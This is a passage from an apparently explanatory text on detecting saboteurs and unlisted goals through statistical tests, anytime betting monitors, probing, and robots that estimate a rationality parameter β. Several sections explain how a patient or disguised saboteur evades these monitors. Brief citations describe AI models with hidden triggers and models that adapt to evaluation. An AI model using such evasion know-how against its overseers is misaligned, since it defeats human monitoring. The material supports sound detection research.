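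IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, runs this contest in its current *HAYSTAC* program (2025), which simulates the movements of a whole population. Some teams insert particular activities and try to make the resulting movements look normal, while other teams try to find them. The program aims to detect 80 percent of anomalous activity and to generate activity so ordinary that detectors find only 10 percent of it.

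## A statistical test of whether an agent behaves as hypothesized

The surveillance matcher rejects a plan when an observation is impossible under it, but most hypotheses about an agent rule out very little. A teammate that wants to restock the packing station might take any action at any step, with some actions more likely than others, so an observer has to judge whether unlikely actions occurred by chance or the hypothesis is wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe a statistical test for this, which they first presented in 2015. The test takes a single hypothesis and a record of the agent's actions, and estimates how unusual that record would be if the hypothesis were true.

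A hypothesis here is any rule that gives a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far, such as a candidate goal combined with the noisily rational model. The test does not compare the hypothesis with rivals, so it avoids the problem of the warehouse recognizer, whose posterior for the wrong goal reached 0.999 because the other listed goal fit even worse. Standard tests of fit do not need rival hypotheses either, but they usually assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, which an agent that reacts to others does not produce.

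### How the test works

The test compares the agent's actions with simulated ones. At each step, the algorithm draws an action from the probabilities that the hypothesis gives for the agent's current situation. These simulated actions form a record of what the agent might have done if the hypothesis were true. The algorithm grades the real and simulated records with a score function and averages the difference between their scores over all the steps so far.

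A single difference means little, because scores vary by chance. The algorithm therefore simulates more records under the hypothesis, 50 in most of the experiments, and calculates the same difference for each. These differences show how much chance alone can produce. If the real record's difference lies far outside their range, the algorithm rejects the hypothesis.

To decide what counts as far outside, the algorithm fits a curve to the simulated differences. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the differences eventually follow a normal distribution, but early in an interaction their distribution can lean heavily to one side. They therefore use the skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter for the lean. A p-value is normally the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. As a shortcut, the algorithm instead divides the height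 of the curve at the observed difference by the height at the peak, and rejects the hypothesis if the ratio is below a threshold, which was 0.01 in the experiments. This test requires stronger evidence to reject a hypothesis than an ordinary p-value test with the same threshold. On a normal curve, for example, the height falls to a hundredth of the peak about three standard deviations from the center, where the ordinary two-sided p-value is about 0.0024.

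The observer has to supply the score function, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy try three. The simplest divides the probability of the action taken by the highest probability that the hypothesis gave to any action at that step, and averages the results:

score = (1/t) · Σ p(action taken) / p(most probable action),

where the sum runs over the t steps observed so far. An agent that always takes the most probable action scores 1. The second function compares the probability of the action taken with that of an action drawn at random from the hypothesis, and gives a higher score the closer they are. The third is based on frequencies. It measures how far the agent's overall use of each action overlaps with the average probability that the hypothesis gave to that action.

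Each score misses some wrong hypotheses, so the algorithm can combine them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy require the true hypothesis to get the highest expected score, and state that the first score generally meets this requirement. A simple counterexample is a hypothesis that makes every action equally likely. It gets a perfect 1 on the first score whatever the agent does, so that score can never reject it, and neither can the second. The frequency score can reject it. If an agent that supposedly picks among four actions at random always takes the same one, the overlap is only 0.25.

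A second score can also expose an agent that has adjusted its behavior to pass the first. In the warehouse, the saboteur that disguised 59 steps out of 100 had exactly the same average surprise as an honest teammate. Its ratio score would average 0.71, compared with 0.76 for an honest teammate. That gap is only 1.6 standard deviations after 100 steps but grows to 3.1 after 400.

### Five steps worked by hand

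Albrecht and Ramamoorthy illustrate the problem with an agent that chooses among three actions. The first three columns below come from their example, and the last two show the ratio score applied to it.

| Step | Action taken | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Score of the action taken | Expected score if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
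| 2 | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.47 | 0.81 |

At step 1, for example, the agent took an action with probability 0.1 when the most probable action had probability 0.6, a ratio of about 0.17. The agent took no action that the hypothesis ruled out, but it scored 0.47, and the expected score was 0.81.

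With so few steps, we can list every sequence of actions that the hypothesis allows. The sequences that score 0.47 or lower have a total probability of about 0.3 percent, so an ordinary test at the 0.01 level would reject the hypothesis. The algorithm would not reject it, because its shortcut gives a p-value of about 0.04 when the curve is fitted accurately.

Five steps are too few for a firm decision, because a single action can reverse the result. If the agent had begun with action 3, the most probable one, and otherwise acted the same, it would have scored 0.64. About 8 percent of agents that fit the hypothesis would score that low or lower. Fifty simulated records are also too few to show directly how rare a score of 0.47 is. Most sets of 50 would contain no score that low, so the estimate would depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

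### How often the test was right

In their first experiments, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used agents that chose actions from a random probability distribution at each step and ignored what the other agent did. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each. The hypothesis was true in half of them and was a different random behavior in the rest. They repeated this for agents with 2, 10 and 20 possible actions. The test's accuracy, meaning the share of steps at which it correctly kept or rejected the hypothesis, was often close to 100 percent and did not fall with more actions. The calculations took less than 10 milliseconds per step.

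These results are weaker evidence of the test's speed than they might seem. In an interaction of 10,000 steps, a test can miss a false hypothesis for the first 100 steps and still be 99 percent accurate. A saboteur that behaves as expected most of the time could also take longer to detect than a random behavior unrelated to the hypothesized one, which would differ from it at almost every step.

The frequency score was very bad at rejecting false hypotheses. Over many steps, the random distributions average out, so every random behavior uses all the actions about equally often. The agent's overall frequencies then match the average prediction of any such hypothesis, true or false. The same would happen with a robot that is predicted to turn left on odd steps and right on even ones but does the reverse. Every turn is wrong, yet half are to the left, as predicted. Adding either of the other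 scores solved the problem, though combining the frequency score with the second one required much more evidence when there were many actions. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, earlier tests compared predictions with frequencies over a window of past actions. Such a window helps little with the robot, because the frequencies still match over any even number of steps and differ by only one turn over an odd number.

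The second set of experiments used agents that respond to the other player's actions. These agents played 78 simple games with two actions per player and ten interactions per game. Some tried to lead the other player to a particular outcome or follow it there, and some of these punished deviations. The others were decision trees or small neural networks produced by simulated evolution. The test was generally good at keeping true hypotheses about these agents but had mixed success at rejecting false ones, whichever scores it used.

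Albrecht and Ramamoorthy trace the failures to the observer's own behavior. The observer is also a player in these games, and it sees only how the other agent responds to the moves it makes. When they made the observer play at random, accuracy improved significantly, especially for the decision trees. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) explain in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that each tree chooses its action based on the other player's last three moves. With two possible moves, there are only eight such histories. An observer that keeps repeating one move soon produces the same history every time, while one that plays at random will probably produce all eight within a few dozen steps. Accuracy remained fairly low for the neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities.

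### Testing a whole list of goals

Albrecht and colleagues point out that an observer with several hypotheses can test each one separately, or average their predictions, weighted by their posteriors, and test the mixture as a single hypothesis. An observer who tests them separately can raise an alarm for an unlisted goal when the test rejects every goal on the list. An agent with a listed goal will set off this alarm only if the test wrongly rejects that goal, so a longer list does not cause more false alarms, though it does give a saboteur more goals to imitate.

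Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the observer then construct new hypotheses or fall back on a cautious default, such as the plan with the best worst-case result. They also show that an incorrect list does not always lead to bad decisions. In one of their examples, a player alternates between left and right, and the observer's task is to choose the same action at the same time. The observer's two hypotheses are that the player always goes right and that it repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right on the second move, so the observer completes the task by then.

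Now suppose the observer's only hypothesis is that the player alternates starting with right, when it actually starts with left. The observer will choose the wrong action every time and still expect to succeed on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of hypotheses critical if it can trap an observer in such a cycle. One remedy they propose is to add a hypothesis that learns from the player's moves. Testing the original hypothesis would also help, since the player's first move had probability zero under it.

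They derive several guarantees by comparing this observer with an ideal one that always knows how the other agents will behave. The weakest is that if the ideal observer has some chance of completing its task, so does the real one. This holds if the hypotheses are not critical and the real observer only takes actions from which success is truly possible. The strongest is that both observers are equally likely to finish within any given number of steps. This holds if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the two interactions, meaning that they move between corresponding states with the same probabilities.

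Software can check this condition efficiently, but only if the designer knows how the other agents really behave. The guarantees also cover only the observer's own task, so a warehouse robot with the wrong hypothesis about its teammate might finish restocking on time while the teammate shuts off the sprinklers.

In a later paper, *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2019) let each hypothesis contain adjustable numbers, which the observer estimates during the interaction. A single hypothesis can then cover many versions of a behavior, such as pursuing the same goal more or less carefully. This should reduce false alarms about honest agents with unusual habits. But it has the same drawback as the tolerance setting in the surveillance system, because a hypothesis that can fit more behavior may also fit a saboteur's.

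### Checking continuously

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm can run at every step, which is a problem if one rejection is enough to raise an alarm. Even if a false rejection is unlikely at any given step, an agent that behaves as hypothesized has 10,000 chances to trigger a false alarm over 10,000 steps. The accuracy figures average over steps, so they don't show how often such agents were rejected at least once. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) likens reapplying a fixed-sample test to a growing record to p-hacking, the practice of repeating analyses until one looks significant.

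Their alternative works like a series of bets against the hypothesis. The observer starts with one unit of money and, after each action, multiplies it by the action's probability under some other hypothesis, divided by its probability under the hypothesis being tested. The observer raises an alarm if the money reaches 100 units. If the tested hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the observer watches.

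In the warehouse example, the catch-all hypothesis can serve as the alternative. The money then grows by a factor of 1.25 per step and passes 100 after 21 steps. If the alternative instead gave the saboteur's actions a probability of 0.4, twice what goal A gives them, the money would pass 100 after only 7 steps. With a badly chosen alternative, the test would never raise the alarm. This method therefore requires guessing what a saboteur might do, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test avoids.

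The observer can hedge by betting on many alternatives. If the money were split equally among 100 alternatives, including the one with 0.4, that one would still trigger the alarm within 14 steps. Gauthier and colleagues tested a version of this in a simulated chase on a grid, where a predator mixed random moves with pursuit in proportions not given to the monitor. The monitor detected the pursuit, but it had a description of pursuit in advance and lacked only the proportion. If a saboteur had an unlisted goal, the monitor would lack both the description of the behavior and its proportion.

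For small deviations, the time to detection grows with the inverse square of their size, both in the theoretical analysis and in simulations. This favors a patient saboteur. A saboteur that halves its share of harmful steps goes undetected for about four times as long, so it takes about twice as many harmful steps before the alarm.

A saboteur can also make itself harder to detect by waiting. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm averages the running score over all the steps so far, so early actions count many times. The first action carries 46 percent of the weight in the five-step example, and the second half of a long record carries only about 15 percent. If a teammate behaved well for months and then changed, its new behavior would have little effect on the average.

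In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) faced a milder form of this problem in a swarm of robots that spread out to watch an area. An antagonist tries to take over one region so that no other robot will see what happens there. They trained a neural network on simulations of normal robots to estimate the probability of each movement, and flagged any robot whose movements had too low an average log-probability. This is nearly the same as measuring average surprise, and it requires no examples of sabotage.

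The tests covered five kinds of antagonist, with 1,000 simulated runs for each. The detector caught at least 80 percent of every kind and falsely flagged fewer than 5 percent of normal robots. Normal robots outnumbered antagonists by more than 50 to 1, so a 5 percent rate would mean at least 2.5 false alarms per antagonist. The detector took longest to catch a robot that moved normally until it was near its proper position and then crept toward its target in small steps. It flagged some antagonists at first, but they then made enough normal movements to bring their average back above the threshold. Another antagonist happened to start in a good position and could hold its target region while moving almost exactly as a normal robot would.

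### Situations that have not arisen

That last robot is close to a case that no passive test can solve. If a saboteur differs from an honest agent only in situations that have not yet arisen, both would have produced the same record with the same probability, so no score, threshold or sample size can distinguish them. For example, if a guard will disable the alarm only on the night of a particular delivery, a passive test cannot distinguish him from an honest guard before that night.

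Probing can help by creating such situations deliberately. Albrecht and colleagues describe two kinds of player that cooperate as long as the observer does. After each betrayal by the observer, one kind switches to permanent retaliation with probability 0.1, and the other with probability 0.5. An observer that always cooperates cannot tell which kind it faces. If it considers both equally likely and a single betrayal triggers immediate retaliation, it can raise the probability of the second kind to five sixths. Both kinds then retaliate forever, so the observer can learn nothing more and has permanently lost the player's cooperation.

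Random probing works well only when there are few situations to try. Eight histories are enough to test a decision tree that remembers three moves, but an agent that reacts to one particular sequence of 20 moves could have any of about a million triggers. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) notes that software testers who see only a system's inputs and outputs can never be sure their model of it is correct without strong assumptions, such as a limit on its number of internal states. Without such a limit, the realistic aim is to find faults quickly.

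*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in AI models. It considers a safe and an unsafe model that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs. Each test input has a probability of at most ε of being a trigger. If ε is 1 in 10,000, an evaluation with 1,000 independent inputs has less than a 10 percent chance of including even one trigger. The observer can raise this chance by choosing each probe based on earlier results, but this invalidates many standard tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses that problem with the same kind of betting method that Gauthier and colleagues use.

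Better probes still depend on the agent's cooperation. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (2018) trains an observer to set up situations that reveal as much as possible about another agent, and finds that this produces more accurate models. But it assumes that the agent always reveals its skills and intentions truthfully, and a saboteur that recognizes a probe can respond as an honest agent would. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that when a system adapts to being evaluated, passing a finite behavioral test does not establish its underlying aims. A probe is therefore more informative if the agent cannot distinguish it from ordinary work, or if a saboteur would lose a real opportunity by ignoring it.

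## Robots that notice when no known goal explains a person's actions

A statistical test ends with a decision to keep or reject a hypothesis, but a robot working beside a person needs something more gradual because it has to keep moving while the evidence comes in. Three systems from overlapping teams at the University of California, Berkeley, use the confidence parameter β for this. Recognizers based on the noisily rational model typically fix β in advance, often at 1, whereas these robots estimate it from the person's actions. If the estimate is low for every listed goal, the actions look nearly random whichever goal the robot considers, and the real goal may be missing from the list.

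With β fixed at 1, each of the warehouse saboteur's actions had a probability of 0.2, and the poor fit appeared as a residual. The value of β that makes these actions most probable is about 0.3. At that value, each action has a probability of about 0.26, and the average surprise is exactly what the model predicts. The residual therefore disappears, and the low β indicates the poor fit instead.

### Keeping away from a pedestrian

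Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied this idea to a small quadcopter that has to cross a room where someone is walking. The robot predicts the person's path by assuming a direct route to a known place. It assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule whenever the person moves.

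A simplified example in which β can only be 10 or 0.05 shows how quickly the robot's confidence can fall. Suppose the person is 10 meters from the known goal and can step one meter toward it, away from it or to either side. A step to the left makes the whole route about 1.05 meters longer. The probability of that step is about 0.00003 if β is 10 and about 0.25 if β is 0.05, so seeing it once multiplies the odds of the lower value by about 9,000. A step toward the goal multiplies the odds of the higher value by only 3.8, so the robot would have to see about seven of them to regain the confidence it lost from one sideways step.

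When β is low, the predicted positions spread out in every direction. The robot then leaves the person more room, because it rejects any plan with an estimated collision probability above 1 percent. Between observations, it makes its probabilities for the different values of β slightly more equal, so older movements count for less. A long record of good behavior would therefore protect a saboteur less than it would in a test that averages over the whole interaction.

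Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter, so the walkers could not react to it. They compared a robot that estimated β with two that fixed it, at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the robot that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people visited two known goals and then walked to an unlisted one, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β reached its destination several seconds sooner. The fixed values were deliberately extreme, so these results do not show how the method compares with a moderate fixed value.

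In the coffee-spill setting, the person's goal was on the list and only the robot's map was wrong, but β fell as it would for an unlisted goal. A robot that only has to stay out of the way doesn't need to tell these cases apart.

### Learning from demonstrations and pushes

A robot that learns from people may draw a false lesson from input that none of its hypotheses explains. Bobu and colleagues extended the method to a robot arm that learns how someone wants it to carry a cup. Here a hypothesis is a set of weights on three features of a path: its efficiency, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The robot considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and updates the probability of each combination. The weights must have a fixed overall size, because doubling every weight and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

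In the first study, 12 people guided the robot arm from a shelf to a table. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the correct weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop. When the robot considered all 12 demonstrations together, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's features. The robot assigned almost equal probability to all the weights and judged the lowest values of β most likely.

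People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. Bobu and colleagues estimate β by comparing the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table will push straight down. Someone who is trying to turn it upright may also lower it a little, but the push will look like an inefficient way to lower it. A second group of 12 people gave one push each, and the estimated β was significantly higher when the model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). The researchers used these data to convert β into a probability that the model's features can explain a push. The robot changes its weights less when this probability is lower.

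They then tested the complete method on 12 participants with four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant tried both a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed. When the feature was missing, the path of the robot that estimated β was significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and its weights moved less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was included, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted; a low β can keep a robot from learning something false, but it does not add the missing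 feature.

### Who controls the arm

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick or keyboard while the robot adjusts the commands to help reach the goal it has inferred. If the robot infers the wrong goal, its adjustments get in the person's way. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a system called CASA, which gives the robot less control when β, the estimate of how well a known goal explains the person's input, is low.

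CASA first calculates the excess cost, E, of the observed path for each goal. This is the cost of the path so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish from there, minus the cost of the best path from the start. Turning E into a probability requires comparing the observed path with every other possible path. Zurek and colleagues approximate this comparison by treating the cost as quadratic near the best path. Apart from factors that do not depend on β, this gives

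P(path | goal, β) ∝ β^(tk/2) · exp(−βE),

where t is the number of time steps and k is the number of dimensions in each action. The first factor favors a high β, because high confidence concentrates probability near the best path. The second penalizes a high β if the person has strayed from that path. The logarithm is (tk/2) · ln β − βE, and its derivative with respect to β is tk/(2β) − E. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate:

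β = tk / (2E).

An agent with confidence β should waste about 1/(2β) per dimension at each step, and the estimate is the value at which this expected waste equals the waste observed. CASA then mixes the user's command with the best action for the most probable goal. The user's share is 1/β, or 100 percent if β is 1 or less. With 20 steps and two dimensions, tk is 40, and the excess cost determines control as follows:

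| Excess cost | Estimated β | User's share of control | Robot's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

If β falls below a threshold for every known goal, the robot concludes that the user's goal is not one of them and asks for demonstrations so that it can learn the goal.

These numbers depend on the units of cost. Measuring distance in centimeters instead of meters would make every excess cost 100 times larger and every β 100 times smaller, and the robot would hardly ever help. Bobu and colleagues recommend using a few simulated paths to set the threshold. In practice, Zurek and colleagues add a constant to E, which keeps β from growing without limit when the path is almost perfect.

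### Certain of the wrong goal

Other shared-control systems give the robot more control as the posterior of the most probable goal rises. Zurek and colleagues compared this approach with CASA on a direct path to a goal the robot did not know. The path passed near one of the robot's two known goals. The posterior of that goal quickly rose to 1, which would have taken all control away from the user and sent the arm to the wrong place. The estimated β of both known goals stayed low, so CASA would have left the user in full control.

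The formulas show how this can happen. Suppose that after 20 steps the excess cost is 40 for one known goal and 60 for the other. With β fixed at 1 and other factors equal, the odds favoring the first goal are exp(20), or about 485 million to one. But when β is estimated for each goal, the values are 0.5 and 0.33, both too low for the robot to take any control.

Researchers still build systems that rely on the posterior. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that uses the operator's gaze and its own motion to infer which goal on a finite list the operator is pursuing. The robot sets its autonomy by the entropy of the posterior, which is high when the probability is spread evenly across the goals and close to zero when one goal has nearly all of it. At low entropy, the robot takes over completely. An operator reaching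 for an unlisted object would lose control if a wrong goal came to dominate the posterior, as one did in the CASA experiment.

Zurek and colleagues also tested CASA on 11 people, most with a technical background, who steered a simulated arm with a keyboard because the pandemic ruled out a physical robot. Each person did the task three ways: with no assistance, with CASA, and with an older method that gives the robot more control as the arm approaches the predicted goal. When the goal was known, CASA reduced both effort and error compared with no assistance and performed about as well as the older method.

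Two tasks had missing goals: reaching an unknown location and pouring from a cup. On these, CASA required significantly less effort than the older method (p = 0.0005) and led to less error (p = 0.005). It performed about the same as no assistance, as expected when the robot hands over control. The older method produced smoother motion in the pouring task, apparently because it forced people toward the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. Participants then gave five demonstrations of each missing goal. After learning from them, CASA reduced effort on both tasks compared with no assistance, and participants now rated its help as useful.

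*SARI* (2022) takes a similar approach but learns to help from repeated interactions with the user. It trains a discriminator, a program that estimates whether the current task resembles earlier ones. If the task does not, the robot returns control to the user.

### A planner that becomes less certain

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, applied a similar idea to recognizers that use planning software. They found that the formula of Ramírez and Geffner can favor one goal more strongly as an agent's behavior becomes less rational. The formula gives each goal a likelihood of 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the extra cost of a plan that contains the observed actions. In the walk across the grid described earlier, two goals had extra costs of 0.83 and 3.17, which made the first about 7.5 times as probable as the second. If the agent had also taken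 a detour that helped with neither goal and added five to both costs, the ratio would have grown to 10.4. This happens because the 1 in the denominator dampens differences between small costs but matters less as the costs grow. Masters and Sardina remove the 1, so that a useless detour alone no longer changes the ratio.

They then let β depend on a rationality measure. For each goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that contains the observed actions, and take the highest result:

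RM = max over goals of (best cost / best cost given the observed actions).

An agent on an ideal path to any listed goal scores 1, and one that has doubled the cost of reaching every goal scores 0.5. β is this score raised to a power (2 in the paper's examples), so the second agent's β would be 0.25.

In one of these examples, an agent heads efficiently toward one of three goals and then walks in circles, repeatedly returning to the same cell. The table gives the posterior probability of the leading goal under each method.

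| Visit to the cell | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 1 | Masters and Sardina | Their value of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 3rd | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 10th | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.005 |

By the tenth visit, the new method assigns almost equal posterior probabilities to the three goals. An agent that hasn't moved yet also has equal posteriors, as does one that has circled back to its starting point, so equal posteriors alone don't show that the known goals fail to explain an agent's actions. The rationality measure distinguishes these two agents because it is 1 for the one that hasn't moved and lower for the one that has circled back.

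Masters and Sardina also describe a cook whose possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasteful for two of these goals but makes sense for the third, so it does not lower the rationality measure. Heating the oven is wasteful for all three. They call such behavior irrational whatever the goal, but a cook baking bread would have good reason to heat the oven. They suggest that a recognizer could use low confidence to flag possible deception, and that a low rationality measure could prompt closer surveillance, perhaps by a person.

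The measure is a ratio, so unlike CASA's β, it does not depend on the units of cost. But it covers the agent's whole path, and Masters and Sardina leave open how confidence should recover when an erratic agent returns to normal. *Expecting the unexpected*, the journal version of their paper, adds that the older formulas' odd results may become noticeable only when an agent is highly irrational.

### Missing goals and ordinary mistakes

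Estimating β helps only if the model of how people make mistakes is roughly right. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing objective from a fault in that model. In one of their tests, they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the robot's features. The robot added up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to the table at once and then moved it sideways. Most people lowered it gradually. The method treated these natural movements as poor attempts, so a single demonstration did not clearly identify the objective. The robot became reasonably confident only after combining all 12 demonstrations. Zurek and colleagues note a similar problem with CASA, which may mistake a very clumsy operator for someone with a new goal.

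The same parameter can describe human error even when no goal is missing. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) considers language models trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. It proposes using a lower β to mark a choice as unreliable when a cognitive bias is likely to have distorted the person's judgment.

One remedy is to learn what mistakes agents make. Elhadad and colleagues trained a separate model for each goal on examples of agents pursuing it, including agents that made pointless turns before every step. With six possible goals and 30 percent of the path visible, their best recognizer had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for one that had learned good routes by trial and error. If such a model describes ordinary mistakes accurately, a poor fit is stronger evidence of a missing goal. But this method requires examples for every listed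 goal, and the recognizer still has to choose one of the listed goals.

Another remedy is to estimate confidence separately for each feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. This person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it. In their model, a feature affects the probability of a path only through the product of its weight and its β. This product is zero if either factor is zero, so it's impossible to determine from the demonstrations whether the person didn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

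Their robot therefore tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the robot makes a simpler request: it asks the person to choose between two paths that differ in the uncertain feature. In simulations with few questions, this improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8 percent. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they can find a neglected feature only if it is on the list. They also rely on truthful answers, and a saboteur who planned to damage the laptop could reply that its distance does not matter.

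### When a wrong goal fits well

Both low and high values of β can be misleading. Bobu and colleagues repeated the test in which people kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the body now also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. When other people took a short route without avoiding the laptop, the robot's confidence correctly stayed low.

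The risk of such a coincidence can grow quickly with the length of the list. Suppose that each listed goal independently has a 5 percent chance of fitting a path to an unlisted goal well enough to produce a high β. With 10 listed goals, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will hide the unlisted goal, and with 50 there is a 92 percent chance. Real goals overlap, so the chances would not multiply this way exactly, but the risk would still grow with the list. CASA faces this problem as it learns, because each goal it adds might also explain the next unfamiliar action.

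Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot with a rich set of hypotheses needs more varied data, because a wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain all of it. In the example with 50 goals, the chance that any single goal fits three unrelated paths is about 0.6 percent. An honest teacher can provide varied paths, but a saboteur can keep repeating the kind that a listed goal explains.

Some newer systems build the list of possible goals from what a camera sees. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses computer vision to find candidate objects, then scores each by how well the user's command points toward it and how close the arm is to it. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) identifies objects or parts of objects that a robot hand could grasp. In tests on recordings of one operator, it identified the correct group of candidates in all 20 manipulation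 steps and took an average of 3.7 seconds to reach a confident prediction. This approach can handle objects that nobody listed. But every step in the *GUIDER* tests involved grasping something, so they do not show how the system would handle a different kind of goal, such as blocking a door.

Other systems use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to propose what the user wants. According to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), the top proposal often switches back and forth, and the model's stated confidence can be unreliable even when its predictions are accurate. Even with a broad list of proposed goals, these systems still need a reliable way to measure how well each goal fits the user's actions.

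### Why a saboteur should not get control

CASA treats a low β as a sign that the robot has failed to understand a legitimate request. That makes sense for someone operating an assistive arm, who has the right to decide where it goes. But if the operator is a saboteur, the robot gives them full control just when their behavior becomes suspicious. It then prompts the saboteur to demonstrate the harmful task and helps with it the next time. The saboteur doesn't need to hide, because erratic movements are enough to make the robot stop interfering.

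A robot could use the same estimate but respond differently. Fisac and colleagues' robot keeps its distance, which is sensible whether a person is lost, avoiding a spill or planning harm. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore a correction it cannot explain and continue its task. Ignoring the correction would prevent a saboteur from influencing the robot, but the robot could also ignore an honest person trying to prevent an accident. If the robot stops, it would be safer to ask someone other than the person whose behavior raised the warning.

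A saboteur who understands the method can also keep β high. Masters and Sardina cite research in which people trying to draw deceptive paths typically drew spirals and zigzags, which would score very low on the rationality measure. A more careful saboteur would waste no more effort than an honest agent does. In the noisily rational model, the estimate of β for a goal depends on how much effort the actions take on average, whatever they accomplish. The disguised warehouse saboteur spends almost exactly as much effort on average as an honest teammate, so its estimated β is also 1.

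## Recognizing goals with an incomplete model of the agent's actions

An error in the domain model can make a listed goal look unlisted, as with the coffee spill missing from the quadcopter's map. For example, if the model omits one of an action's requirements, the agent's steps to meet that requirement look pointless.

One remedy is to record which parts of the model are uncertain and allow for them when scoring goals. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, give the example of a gas burner that may or may not require the cook to press a spark button. They built a recognizer that can work with such a model, and Pereira describes and tests it in more detail in a doctoral thesis, *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020).

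### Marking the uncertain parts

In their formulation, the observed agent plans with a complete and correct model, but the recognizer has an incomplete one. Each action in the recognizer's model has known preconditions and effects, and may also have possible ones, which may or may not be real. A model with K possible preconditions and effects can therefore be completed in 2^K ways. If K is ten, there are 1,024 complete models, one of which is true. A kitchen domain in Pereira's tests had an average of about 6 × 10^25 complete models, too many to check one by one.

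The recognizer instead makes the most optimistic assumptions. It ignores possible preconditions and the facts that actions delete, and it assumes that every fact an action might add becomes true. A goal that cannot be reached even under these assumptions cannot be reached in any complete model.

### Finding and counting landmarks

The recognizer scores goals by their landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. To stack block A on block B, for example, a robot hand must at some point hold A. Landmarks therefore help it recognize a listed goal when the agent pursues that goal by an unfamiliar plan. Pereira and Meneguzzi use only landmarks that are facts.

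Their algorithm finds landmarks by building a graph of what the agent could achieve. It starts with the facts that are true at the beginning, adds every action whose known preconditions are among them, adds the facts that those actions might produce, and repeats this until the goal appears. It then works backward from the goal. For each landmark it has found, it looks up the actions that could produce that fact and treats their preconditions as candidates. To test a candidate, it removes every action that could produce that candidate and rebuilds the graph. If the goal can no longer be reached, the candidate is a landmark.

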